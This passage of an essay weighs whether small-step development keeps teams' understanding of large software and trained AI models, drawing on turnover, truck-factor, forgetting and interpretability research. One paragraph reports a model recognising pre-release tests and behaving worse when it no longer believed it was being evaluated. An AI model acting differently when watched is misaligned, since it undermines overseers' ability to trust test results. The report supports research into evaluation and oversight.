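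The objection refutes the idea that large systems used to be fully understood and no longer are. Neither Naur's argument nor Storey's depends on that idea, because both concern what a team knows collectively, which can also be lost. A team might lose the only person who knew some part of the system, or keep all its experts but lose track of who they are. According to *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), teams depend on knowing "who knows what", and staff turnover and working at a distance disrupt this.

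People can also believe they share an understanding when they don't. *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (2020) examines three organisations that continuously released small changes. It focuses on requirements about a system's qualities, such as how easy it is to maintain, rather than its functions. Sometimes a developer wrongly assumed that everyone else meant the same thing by a term, and so never raised it. The organisations judged 78 percent of the missing shared understanding to be avoidable, and in many cases they recognised the harm only when they discussed it with the researchers. *Continuously Managing NFRs* (2021) treats that figure as further evidence that continuous development may reduce shared understanding. The study has no comparison with slower development, because all three organisations released continuously,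 but releasing in small steps clearly didn't keep everyone's understanding aligned.

The study of 17 projects is also less comforting than the objection suggests. In passages quoted in C2 Wiki's *Field Study Of The Software Design Process For Large Systems*, Curtis and his colleagues report that on about a third of the projects, one person had remarkable control over the direction and outcome. These people knew far more about the system's field than their colleagues did, and some were said to have "saved" the system. So some projects probably depended on somebody who knew the plan, even though nobody knew every detail. This fits Naur's view that a theory doesn't divide naturally into parts. If he is right, a team can have an expert on every module but nobody who understands how the modules fit together.

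Another difficulty is deciding what the understanding has to be sufficient for. If it only has to be sufficient for the next change, the ferry programmers had enough, since each of them made a change that worked. They didn't have enough to keep the tax rate in one place, but nobody could have learned that from any single change. A team that judges its understanding by whether the latest change worked can find it sufficient every time and still lose the plan. Tavantzis and colleagues avoid this problem by including future work in their definition, but a team then has to guess what that work will be.

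Understanding can also become insufficient even if nobody forgets anything. Programmers had to handle a much larger share of the system in late releases of OS/360 than in early ones. A team that knew only as much at the end as at the beginning would have known much less than its work required. Whether understanding erodes in this sense depends on how fast a team learns compared with how fast the knowledge it needs grows, and the objection doesn't address either rate.

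Some practitioners tell Storey that developers often don't need this understanding, since managers have always had to trust their teams without knowing the details. Managers can do that as long as somebody on the team knows the details.

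## The case that trained models were never understood, and the reply that they need not be

People who think incremental development preserves understanding and people who fear it erodes understanding both assume that somebody once understood the system. Many AI researchers reject that assumption for trained models. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

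In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares training a model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, which determines roughly where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise choose a model's architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model emerge from these. A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature, but nobody wrote the mechanism that makes a language model prefer one word to another when it summarises a financial document.

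If this is right, small steps can't preserve a mechanistic understanding of the model, and resignations can't destroy one, because nobody ever had it.

### How little researchers say they know

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, and they openly say they have far to go. Anthropic's interpretability team introduces its work by saying of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collect similar statements in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, including a 2024 remark by Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

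These researchers have some interest in stressing how much is still unexplained, but a public attempt to say the opposite went badly. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque AI reasoning, and it later told the UK Parliament the same. LeCun and the programmer John Carmack were among the signatories. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Carmack called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it.

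Yudkowsky and Soares contrast today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In their account, Deep Blue's engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. This is a flattering picture of handwritten software, since knowledge was thinly spread on the large projects that Curtis and his colleagues studied. But the contrast still holds, because somebody chose each part of a handwritten program and could have given a reason for it.

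A 2024 demonstration shows how much work it can take to explain a single error in a trained model. Models of the time often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce had recorded which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a small model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the small model made the mistake, some of the most active positions were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. The number 9.11 does come after 9.9 if both are read as dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that such a fault would have been trivial to find in a five-line program.

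### What they conclude from it

Olah treats the gap mainly as a scientific puzzle. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he points out that nobody can write a program that translates as well as a trained network, and asks how networks do things that people don't know how to do. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that interviewed him, draws the practical conclusion that people who don't know what a machine is doing can't be confident that it will keep working as circumstances change.

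Amodei concludes that interpretability is in a race with models' growing abilities. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful systems work. He wants more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to gain time. In 2025 he bet that within five to ten years researchers would be able to reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he still describes training as "more an art than a science" but rejects the claim that it will inevitably produce models that seek power.

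Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. Lawfare quotes them as expecting everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. They support interpretability research, and once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if it could find a way to. But they don't expect the research to catch up at its present pace, since each new generation of models is usually much more complex than the last. They also warn that reading what happens inside an AI doesn't automatically let anyone change it as they wish.

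So people who agree that trained models were never understood recommend very different things, mostly because they disagree about how badly training will go wrong and how much time is left to find out. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the jumps in complexity, each release already differs too much from the last for interpretability researchers to study it before the next one, however modest the changes look inside the laboratory.

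### What developers do know

Calling models "grown" can overstate how little developers know about them. Developers know the architecture, the training objective and the data, and they can forecast some things very well. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. The K2 models' matching error curves are a regularity of this kind.

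Trott has used the "grown, not made" comparison and likes it because it conveys that people create these systems but don't fully control them. His reservation is that it doesn't specify what people fail to understand, or why. People understand many things less well than a toaster oven, such as dark matter and anaesthesia, for different reasons in each case. He would rather say directly that engineers can't fully explain the abilities they didn't train for.

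He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that somebody trains to puff out exhaust fumes in particular patterns. It learns to do this well and, to everyone's surprise, also learns to drive. Its makers can inspect every cog and have some plausible ideas about why it drives, but they can't say which cogs make it turn.

The comparison with plants also misleads in a way Trott doesn't mention. A gardener can't read the state of every cell in a plant, or copy the plant perfectly and change one thing. Developers can do both with a model. They still lack an explanation, but because they have all the data they could want, they may make progress towards one faster than the comparison suggests.

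It also draws attention away from the pipeline, which people did design. "Never understood" is a fair description of the mechanisms inside the model, but not of the pipeline or of what experienced staff have learned about how their models behave.

### The reply that behaviour is enough

Some researchers accept that nobody understands the mechanisms inside trained models but doubt that this matters much. On this view, a laboratory needs to predict, test and monitor what a model does, but does not need to explain how the model does it.

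*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary, argues that progress on safety doesn't require mechanistic understanding. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every air molecule, and psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. A short explanation must also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

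The commentary favours finding and adjusting broad patterns of activity inside a model, such as those linked to honesty, without working out the detailed mechanism. *The limited upside of interpretability* comes closer to relying on behaviour alone. It argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment in question.

Both arguments also count against testing. Tests cover only a tiny share of the situations a model will meet, so they too will leave out unusual cases. A laboratory also doesn't have the exact environment before release, because users supply much of it, as they did for OS/360.

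### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine offers the best comparison for the behavioural view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium helps people with mood disorders. The philosopher Alex John London used both drugs to argue that doctors shouldn't reject an AI tool merely because it is opaque. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* takes a more cautious position and treats London's argument as the best objection to it.

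Drug regulators accept this kind of ignorance. According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require a known mechanism if a drug shows safety and some efficacy. Of the 361 new drugs the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015, *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions* found no known target in the body for 61, about one in six.

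The main reply is that tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to try. For example, doctors gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness. It was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe, but it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Researchers had seen no such effects in mice or rats before the launch, according to *New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos*. They later found them in rabbits and chicks. Vargesson (2015) explains in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that mice are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits. Vargesson adds that people still dispute what testing the manufacturer did, so the case may reflect carelessness as well as the limits of testing.

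But thalidomide also supports the behavioural view. In 1961 two doctors, one in Germany and one in Australia, identified the drug as the cause of birth defects from what had happened to patients. At the FDA, Frances Kelsey had already kept it off the American market, partly because of reports that it damaged patients' nerves. Drug testing then expanded to several species, and Vargesson knows of no repeat of the disaster. None of this depended on knowing the drug's mechanism. Researchers identified a major molecular target of thalidomide only in 2010, according to *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family*. Better tests and attentive monitoring worked, though too late for the children already harmed.

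### How models differ from medicines

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. Some of the critics they quote say that a drug's trial results often carry over to ordinary practice, while an AI model can fail in another hospital in the same city. One model outperformed expert eye doctors during training, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images impossible for it to grade.

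Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a problem with the model and its training data, and that people can spot it if the developers are open about how they built the model. Explaining each answer wouldn't guarantee that the model works elsewhere, since a wrong answer can come with a sensible-sounding explanation. They are defending tools that advise a doctor, and they think there is a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own.

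Their reply makes the behavioural view more demanding than it first appears, because a doctor can check whether a patient resembles the people in the training data only if somebody knows who those people were. Someone who gives up on explaining the model therefore still needs to know the pipeline.

Unlike a pill, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When researchers altered a test model's internal activity so that it no longer treated its situation as an evaluation, it behaved worse. Amodei compares such a model to a clockwork watch that ticks normally but has a weak part, which somebody could find by opening the case. In principle, looking inside a model could likewise show what it would do in situations nobody can stage, though how well current tools can do this is disputed.

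Aspirin also stays the same from year to year. A chemist who altered the molecule would need to test it again as a new drug. Laboratories alter their models several times a year, so anyone relying on behavioural evidence has to know how much of it still holds after an update.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- **Do teams keep their knowledge as people leave and forget?** The case for small steps depends on it. The behavioural view does too, to the extent that knowing how a model behaves depends on the experience of particular people.
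- **Do teams record their reasons?** No tool can read off the weights why a developer rejected another reward signal. If nobody wrote it down, a laboratory can lose this knowledge even if it never understood the model's mechanisms.
- **Does AI-written code speed up the loss?** Storey expects it to. Somebody who trusts small steps has to show that people can still keep up.
- **Do small changes in training have small effects?** If they don't, a team can understand a change completely and still be wrong about the model it produces. Old test results would also be a poor guide to a new version.
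- **Can tools replace what people no longer know?** Amodei is betting that interpretability will become good enough to diagnose most problems, and the behavioural view relies heavily on tests and monitoring. If neither works well enough, a laboratory that has lost track of its system has little to fall back on.

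## What large projects lose when developers leave

The case for small steps holds only if what a team learned at one step is still available at the next. Code and documents record some of that knowledge, but some of it exists only in the heads of particular people, who may leave. Researchers can rarely test what a departing programmer knew, so they have mostly estimated it from records of who wrote which parts of a program. The method is rough, but it has let them study tens of thousands of projects.

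### How to compute a truck factor

A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of it without anyone who knows it. The name comes from asking how many developers a truck would have to hit before the project was in serious trouble. In 1994, before there was a measure for this risk, a user of the programming language Python asked its mailing list whether Python would survive if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared.

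Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, describe a method that many later studies use. A program goes through the project's change history, leaves out code copied from elsewhere, and merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person. It then gives each developer an authorship score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 (if the developer created the file) + 0.164 × (the developer's own changes) − 0.321 × ln(1 + other people's changes)

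A developer counts as an author of a file, and so as someone who could maintain it, if their score for that file is at least 3.293 and more than 75 percent of the highest score for it. The program then repeatedly removes the developer who is an author of the most files, until more than half of the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

In a hypothetical project with ten files and four developers, Ana alone knows four of the files, Ben alone knows three, and Chen and Dia both know the other three. If Ana leaves, nobody knows four of the files (40 percent). If Ben leaves too, nobody knows seven (70 percent), so the truck factor is 2. But the program can get this wrong. After Ana is removed, Ben, Chen and Dia each know three files, so the program picks whoever comes first in its list. If that is Chen, Dia still knows Chen's files, so the count of unknown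 files stays at four. The program then has to remove a third person and returns 3, which makes the project look safer than it is.

The score also gives extra weight to creating a file. Suppose a founder creates a file and changes it twice, and a colleague then changes it ten times. The founder scores about 3.95 and the colleague about 4.58, so both count as authors. When Avelino and his co-authors showed developers their results, some objected that the method listed people who had left long before.

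The researchers applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. About 65 percent had a truck factor of 1 or 2. Linux had the highest, at 57, even with its device drivers excluded. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 when its thousands of installation recipes were included and 2 when they were not.

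In 84 percent of the valid answers, developers agreed at least partly with the lists of main authors. Only 53 percent agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble if it lost those people. Most who disagreed said that somebody else would take over.

*A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) compared the method's estimates with what developers of 35 projects said the truck factor was. The method was right for all 20 projects with a truck factor of 1, but for only about 30 percent of the 13 projects with a truck factor between 2 and 5. These results overstate its accuracy, since 20 of the 35 projects were included only because their developers had already agreed with its estimate. The method seems good at identifying projects that depend on one person and much less reliable for larger teams, including those that build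 frontier models.

### Projects that lose all their key developers

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) used the method to see what happens when all of a project's key developers (its truck factor) leave. Of the 1,932 popular GitHub projects they studied, 315 (16 percent) had lost all their key developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41 percent) survived, meaning that at least one new person took on enough of the code to count as a key developer.

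One person was usually enough to rescue a project. Of the 33 rescuers who replied to a survey, 17 said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves. They most often mentioned being helped by friendly, active owners or members. Their most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by not having permission to change the main copy of the code.

In 41 percent of the surviving projects, all the new key developers made their first contribution after the old ones had left. Outsiders can evidently learn an abandoned program well enough to keep developing it, which is relevant to Naur's claim that a program dies when its team dissolves. But nobody checked whether they understood the program's original plan. The help newcomers got from existing members also fits Naur's view that people learn a program from those who already know it.

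*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects and found far more abandonment. Of these projects, 89 percent had lost their whole core team at least once, and only 27 percent of the abandoned projects gained a new core developer. Among the abandoned projects, 70 percent lost their core team within their first three years, and most relied on a single core developer.

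The two studies used very different samples. Avelino and his co-authors started from the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages, while Nourry and colleagues accepted any project with at least 20 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), ten contributors and two years of history. Small projects more often depend on one person, and they have fewer users who could take over if that person leaves.

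The studies also seem to have counted departures differently, which probably explains much of the gap. The 2019 study counted developers as having left if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent change. This method missed lone developers who stopped work on code that nobody else touched, because their last change was also the project's last change. The later study counted developers as gone after a year without changes, so it included these abandoned projects.

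Neither percentage is a forecast for an AI laboratory, because many of these projects depended on one or two volunteers, whereas a company can hire replacements. A developer of the programming tool IPython said in the 2016 survey that the project would hire more people if its four main developers left. New staff would still have to learn the code, so for a company, how much knowledge is lost when people leave matters more than whether the project survives.

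### Who knows each part of a large project

A project with a high truck factor can still have parts that only one person knows. In *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects*, Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in 80 open-source projects, each with at least 213,000 lines. They used a simpler measure, the pony factor, which is the smallest number of people who together wrote at least half of the current lines.

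In just over half of the projects, the pony factor, which is the smallest number of people who together wrote half the code, was three or lower. Linux and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, were far above the rest, at 360 and 263. But across the whole sample, a single person had written at least half the code in 87 percent of the files and 82 percent of the folders.

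The text editor Emacs has a fairly high pony factor of 9. Many people wrote its core, but one person wrote most of the version for Java, and one person wrote most of the scripts that build and install the editor. If the author of the installation scripts left, Emacs would still have many experts, but perhaps none who knew how to fix a broken installation.

A team may be able to understand collectively what no member understands alone, as Linux's developers seemed to do by each concentrating on their own part. Pilone and colleagues suggest that in many projects this division of labour leaves only one main author for each part. The arrangement works, since all 80 projects were still active, but a team could lose much of its understanding of a part if that part's main author left.

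Reliance on one main author also takes a long time to change. The median age of folders with one main author was three years, compared with ten years for folders with a pony factor above 5. Many AI training pipelines are probably too young to have reached a pony factor that high unless a laboratory has deliberately spread the work around.

### How much knowledge leaves in a quarter

A large company is unlikely to lose half its experts at once. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016) measured the more ordinary losses from people leaving a few at a time, using Chrome and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They attributed each line of code to the person who last changed it and counted a file as abandoned once people who had left accounted for at least 90 percent of its lines.

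The Avaya project lost an average of 209 files per quarter in this way. Two measures borrowed from finance describe unusually bad quarters. The 95th percentile, a loss that only 5 percent of quarters should reach or exceed, was 642 files. The average loss in that worst 5 percent was 797 files, nearly four times the overall average.

These figures are less precise than they look. According to Nassif and Robillard (2017), in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, the Avaya data covered only 8 quarters and the Chrome data 17. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to those few points and took the extreme values from the curve.

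Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Chromium. The table shows some of their results alongside the original ones, measured in files abandoned per quarter.

| Project | Mean | 95th percentile | Average of the worst 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avaya (original study) | 209 | 642 | 797 |
| Chrome (original study) | 194 | 444 | 709 |
| Chromium (replication) | 268 | 682 | 700 |
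| Linux | 297 | 577 | 1,218 |
| Kodi, a media player | 134 | 397 | 1,069 |
| GIMP, an image editor | 6 | 25 | 65 |

The pattern held in most projects, which had many quarters with small losses and a few with very large ones. GIMP lost no files in at least half of its quarters, but its average loss in the worst 5 percent of quarters was about eleven times its mean quarterly loss. A manager who judged the risk from a typical quarter would badly underestimate it.

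Developers who have written a lot of a project seem less likely to leave it. Both studies simulated the losses if randomly chosen developers had left instead, and these were mostly larger than the real losses. Linux was the exception, with real losses about the same as the simulated ones.

Experienced colleagues also take over much of the work of developers who leave. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, a review of the original study, Wilson (2021) reports that 81 percent of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience, compared with 54 percent at Chrome. So a file's new maintainer often knows the surrounding system, even if they didn't write the file.

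Many abandoned files go years without a new maintainer. In seven of the eight projects that Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more, and in five projects more than half did. Some of these files may work well and need no attention. As with Naur's dead programs, the loss becomes visible only when somebody has to change the code.

### What the remaining developers have to work out

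Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three software companies about times they needed knowledge that had left with a colleague. Interviews like these can describe the experience of inheriting a former colleague's code, which file counts don't measure.

Staff often found it harder to learn what the code was for than what it did. "What's the intent behind this code?" one manager asked. Some staff handled complaints from customers who expected a feature to behave differently. Reading the code showed them what the feature did, but not whether the customer had found a fault or misunderstood the design. In some cases only the original designer could tell them. Staff had enough mechanistic understanding, or could rebuild it, but they had lost the design rationale.

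Documents sometimes made up for the lost knowledge, but the interviewees more often described documents that were missing, out of date or impossible to find. One company deleted a departing employee's recorded explanations along with their other files. Other recordings survived, but developers grew tired of watching an hour of video to answer one question. A manager who had taken notes on a procedure later struggled to understand them, having never carried out the procedure alone.

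Developers could usually rebuild some of the lost knowledge by running the program, tracing faults and reading old support cases. One developer spent three or four long days just finding where a problem was. A company that makes accounting software interviewed its own accountants to find out what the program should do. This again suggests that Naur was too pessimistic about whether lost knowledge can be rebuilt, but right that rebuilding it takes a lot of work.

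How much knowledge a project lost depended partly on how the developer left. An executive at one company asked a departing developer to pick out the relevant code changes and explain each step, and the company kept these as a model for later work. Two weeks' notice was sometimes too short for this kind of handover. Some developers still answered questions by phone after leaving, while some who had only moved to another team were too busy to reply or had forgotten the details. A laboratory could therefore lose access to what someone knows even if that person stays at the company.

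Robillard asked specifically for cases where knowledge was missing and wasn't trying to measure how common these problems are, so smooth handovers are probably more common than the interviews suggest.

### Whether departures lead to failures

If departing developers take knowledge with them, the code they leave behind should have more defects. Audris Mockus, one of the researchers on the Avaya and Chrome study, tested this in 2010 on a large software project at Avaya. Aranda (2011), in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*, reports that recent departures were associated with a higher chance of defects that customers noticed. Recent arrivals were not, perhaps because newcomers started with simple tasks. Code complexity mattered most, but measures of organisational change still explained more than 20 percent of the variation in how fault-prone the code was.

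Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015) found the opposite when they replicated the study on Chrome in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*. After adjusting for how many people shared each part of the code, they found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer defects after release, which they called unexpected. They noted that Avaya had been laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome was growing fast. Departures may do less harm in a growing team because more people can take over the work. The layoffs at Avaya may also have caused defects in other ways, such as by overloading the people who stayed.

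The findings on newcomers conflict too. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (2015) found that the activity of outside newcomers lowered quality in the five projects it examined. On this evidence, turnover can harm software, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the circumstances.

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) described a much larger test at Microsoft. They studied Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries, the program files that computers run. They tried to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the six months after release, using only eight facts about the people who had worked on each one. These included how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had since left the company, and how widely the work was spread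 across Microsoft's departments.

When the model based on who had worked on each binary flagged one as failure-prone, it was right 86 percent of the time, and it found 84 percent of all the failure-prone binaries. Models based on the code or its testing did worse. One that used the amount of recent change to the code scored 79 and 80 percent on the same two measures. Another, based on how much of the code the tests had exercised, scored 84 and 54 percent, so it missed nearly half of the failure-prone binaries.

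This doesn't show that departures caused the failures. The number of engineers who left was one of eight measures. Each measure improved the model, but Nagappan and colleagues don't say how much this one contributed. Difficult parts of Windows might also have attracted more engineers and driven more of them away.

The study also recorded how much experience carried over from one version of Windows to the next. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary that had appeared in an earlier version. Only two had contributed code to the same binary in Windows Server 2003. Another 15 had contributed code to earlier versions of Windows. The remaining 14 had not, though some of them may have worked on Windows in other roles, such as testing.

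Microsoft built Vista on an existing system, and the company as a whole had long experience with Windows. But for a typical binary, most of the people making changes had not written any of its code for the previous server version, so they had not personally followed its development step by step. This should worry anyone who trusts small steps to preserve understanding.

### Whether sharing the work helps

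Having more people work on each part is an obvious remedy, but it can create other problems. Several of the Vista measures assume that a binary becomes more fault-prone as more engineers and departments edit it, because they misunderstand one another and nobody is clearly in charge. Pilone and colleagues cite a study in which Microsoft binaries with many minor contributors tended to have more faults. A replication on seven open-source projects found no significant link after controlling for module size. Adding authors may raise the truck factor without giving anyone a good understanding of the whole.

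Code review may avoid this problem, because reviewers learn about a change without making it. Suppose Chen reviews all of Ana's work in the ten-file project and comes to know Ana's four files. If Ana and Ben leave, only Ben's three files are left with nobody who knows them. At least three people would have to leave before more than half the files were orphaned, so the truck factor rises from 2 to 3 even though the same people write the code.

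Robillard reports that Mirsaeedi and Rigby proposed choosing code reviewers partly to spread knowledge, so that turnover would put fewer files at risk. Pilone and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hajari and colleagues for the view that looser reviewing requirements help spread authorship and knowledge over time. They also warn that sending every change through a few central reviewers can have the opposite effect. Review therefore helps most when a team deliberately assigns some reviews to people who don't already know the code.

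This evidence challenges the most alarming estimates of loss. If review is routine, as it is at many companies, several people may still know a file fairly well after all its authors have left. Counts of abandoned files would then overstate what the project has lost.

How much reviewers learn is less clear. A reviewer can approve a small change without learning the plan behind the code, as with the ferry company's booking program. Reviewers would learn much more by asking the change's author why it is necessary, but busy reviewers may not ask. Wilson recommends regular reviews and pair programming, in which two people write code together, but notes that several people who share knowledge may leave at once.

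### What authorship records miss

Nearly all these measures assume that people understand the code they wrote and that others don't. Both assumptions fail often enough to matter.

Authors may know less about their code than the records suggest. A developer of the programming language Clojure told Avelino and his co-authors that even the original author of old code has to approach it "with essentially fresh eyes". The records can also be wrong about who wrote the code. If a team moves its code to a new storage system, the software may credit every line to whoever made the move, which is one reason Rigby and his co-authors left out the first two years of their data. People who commit AI-written code may never have understood it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how such code affects estimates of expertise and truck factors.

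Some people know more about a project than its change history suggests. Reviewers, designers and documentation specialists may understand a module in detail without having changed many lines. Developers of Symfony, a set of tools for building websites, named 15 people whose loss would endanger the project. One of the 15 had made fewer changes than 21 others but was known for getting the community to discuss proposals. Ferreira and colleagues point out that no method based on change histories would identify such a person.

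The records also don't show what kind of understanding each person has. Someone who wrote a filter for training data may know how it works, why the team wanted it and what happened to the model when the team trained without it. A colleague who later rewrote the filter in a faster language may know only how it works, but could still replace the first person as its recorded author. If the first person then left, the count of abandoned files wouldn't change.

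Some of the most useful knowledge about an AI system may not be tied to any file. A researcher who has watched a dozen training runs go wrong might recognise the early signs of trouble in the next one, even if they wrote very little of the code. One developer in the 2016 survey said the truck factor is mostly about losing "institutional memory", which no automatic system can measure unless all of a project's communication is public.

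## What developers forget and what they never write down

Developers who stay with a project still forget code they wrote. A truck factor doesn't account for this, because it counts them as knowing their files until they leave, even if they last opened those files years ago. Some of what they knew, especially the reasons for their choices, may have existed only in their heads.

### How quickly familiarity fades

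In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) asked developers how well they still knew their own work. They invited 722 people who had recently edited files in ten GitHub projects, and 60 gave usable answers. Each chose a file they had worked on and, without opening it, rated their familiarity with it from 1 (barely knowing its purpose) to 9 (knowing its purpose, use and structure). The researchers treated these ratings as percentages, so a 5 meant 50 percent. They also asked how long the file was and when the developer had last edited it, and dropped anyone whose answers were badly wrong.

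They then compared the ratings with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in the nineteenth century:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share of the material a person still remembers, t is the days since they last studied it, and s is their memory strength, which is higher for people who forget more slowly. A developer who last edited a file 45 days ago and rates their familiarity at 50 percent has a memory strength of −45 / ln(0.5), or about 65 days. The median memory strength was the same for the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day. At that strength, a developer would remember 63 percent of a file after a month, 25 percent after three months and 6 percent after six.

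The curve was much less accurate for developers who had returned to their file. Developers who had edited a file on more days said they knew it better, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. One developer who had edited a file on 43 days still gave it the top rating 151 days after the last edit, when the formula predicts about 10 percent. Developers who had written a larger share of a file also tended to say they knew it better, but this correlation was weaker.

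The 65-day figure probably exaggerates how quickly developers forget. The formula assumes that everyone knew the whole file on the day they edited it, but someone who fixed one line in a colleague's file may never have known the rest. A low rating from that person would look like rapid forgetting. The researchers also acknowledge that the figure fits the single-edit ratings partly because they derived it from those ratings.

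Krüger and colleagues also asked developers how closely they followed the changes that others made to their files. Many said they followed them closely, but these developers rated their familiarity with those files no higher than the rest did. Some may only have skimmed notification emails, so careful review could still help. Still, developers in this sample apparently didn't learn anything from watching changes, which matters for a team that relies on everyone keeping up with a stream of small ones.

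If developers need repeated work to keep their knowledge fresh, incremental development helps preserve their understanding of the parts of a system they keep changing, but not of a part that works well and hasn't been opened for three years.

All of this evidence depends on what developers believed they remembered. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (Ünal, Tüzün and colleagues, 2022) proposed an experiment to measure performance instead. Students would all work on the same unfamiliar program and do a final task on it eight days after starting. Half would do two extra tasks before the final one. In a pilot with four people, the two who did the extra tasks each finished the final task in under 100 minutes, while the other two took 175 and 229 minutes. The faster pair had also been quicker on the first task, though by a smaller margin. Even the full experiment could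 not isolate forgetting, because the extra tasks give students more practice as well as a shorter gap since they last worked on the program.

### What people remember when someone checks

For *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig (2020) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of whom worked on systems of fewer than 10,000 lines with only a few regular contributors. The interviewers picked files and methods (small named blocks of code) from each developer's system and asked the developer to answer questions about them from memory. The interviewer and developer then checked the answers together.

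The developers got about 80 percent right on average. They did best on the architecture, meaning the main parts of the system and how they connect. They also did well on what a file was for and which data it changed. They did worse on the details of individual methods, such as what inputs a method needs, with average scores between 55 and 75 percent. Fewer than half could say how big a file was or when someone had last changed it.

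It is sensible to forget such details, since anyone can look up a file's size in a second and a method's inputs are written at the top of it. Developers also tended to remember what they considered important, and all 17 thought it important to be able to draw the architecture from memory. Surprisingly, Krüger and Hebig found no significant link between correct answers about code and the time since the developer had last edited it. The 2018 curve may describe fading confidence or fading detail better than the loss of knowledge people need for their work.

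The results are encouraging for small systems, but a file's purpose is only part of its design rationale, and Krüger and Hebig didn't ask about rejected options. They also had to let developers judge some of their own answers, because often nobody else could say what a file was meant to do. A developer who misremembers a file's purpose might well mark a wrong answer as correct.

The study gives little support for relying on self-assessment. Krüger and Hebig asked the developers four times during the interview how well they knew their system. These ratings did not correlate significantly with how many questions they answered correctly, though with 17 people the test could have detected only a strong correlation. About half lowered their ratings along the way, some because the questions made them notice gaps in their knowledge, and most ended up rating themselves below their actual scores.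 Four admitted that they had rated themselves on gut feeling.

According to *Source Code Comprehension* (Wyrich, 2023), few studies have compared common measures of how well people understand code, and most of those found that the measures don't correlate with one another. One developer may feel sure of a program but answer questions about it incorrectly, while another may answer correctly but be slow to change it. So when a manager asks a team whether it still understands the system, even an honest answer may be unreliable.

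### The question that code doesn't answer

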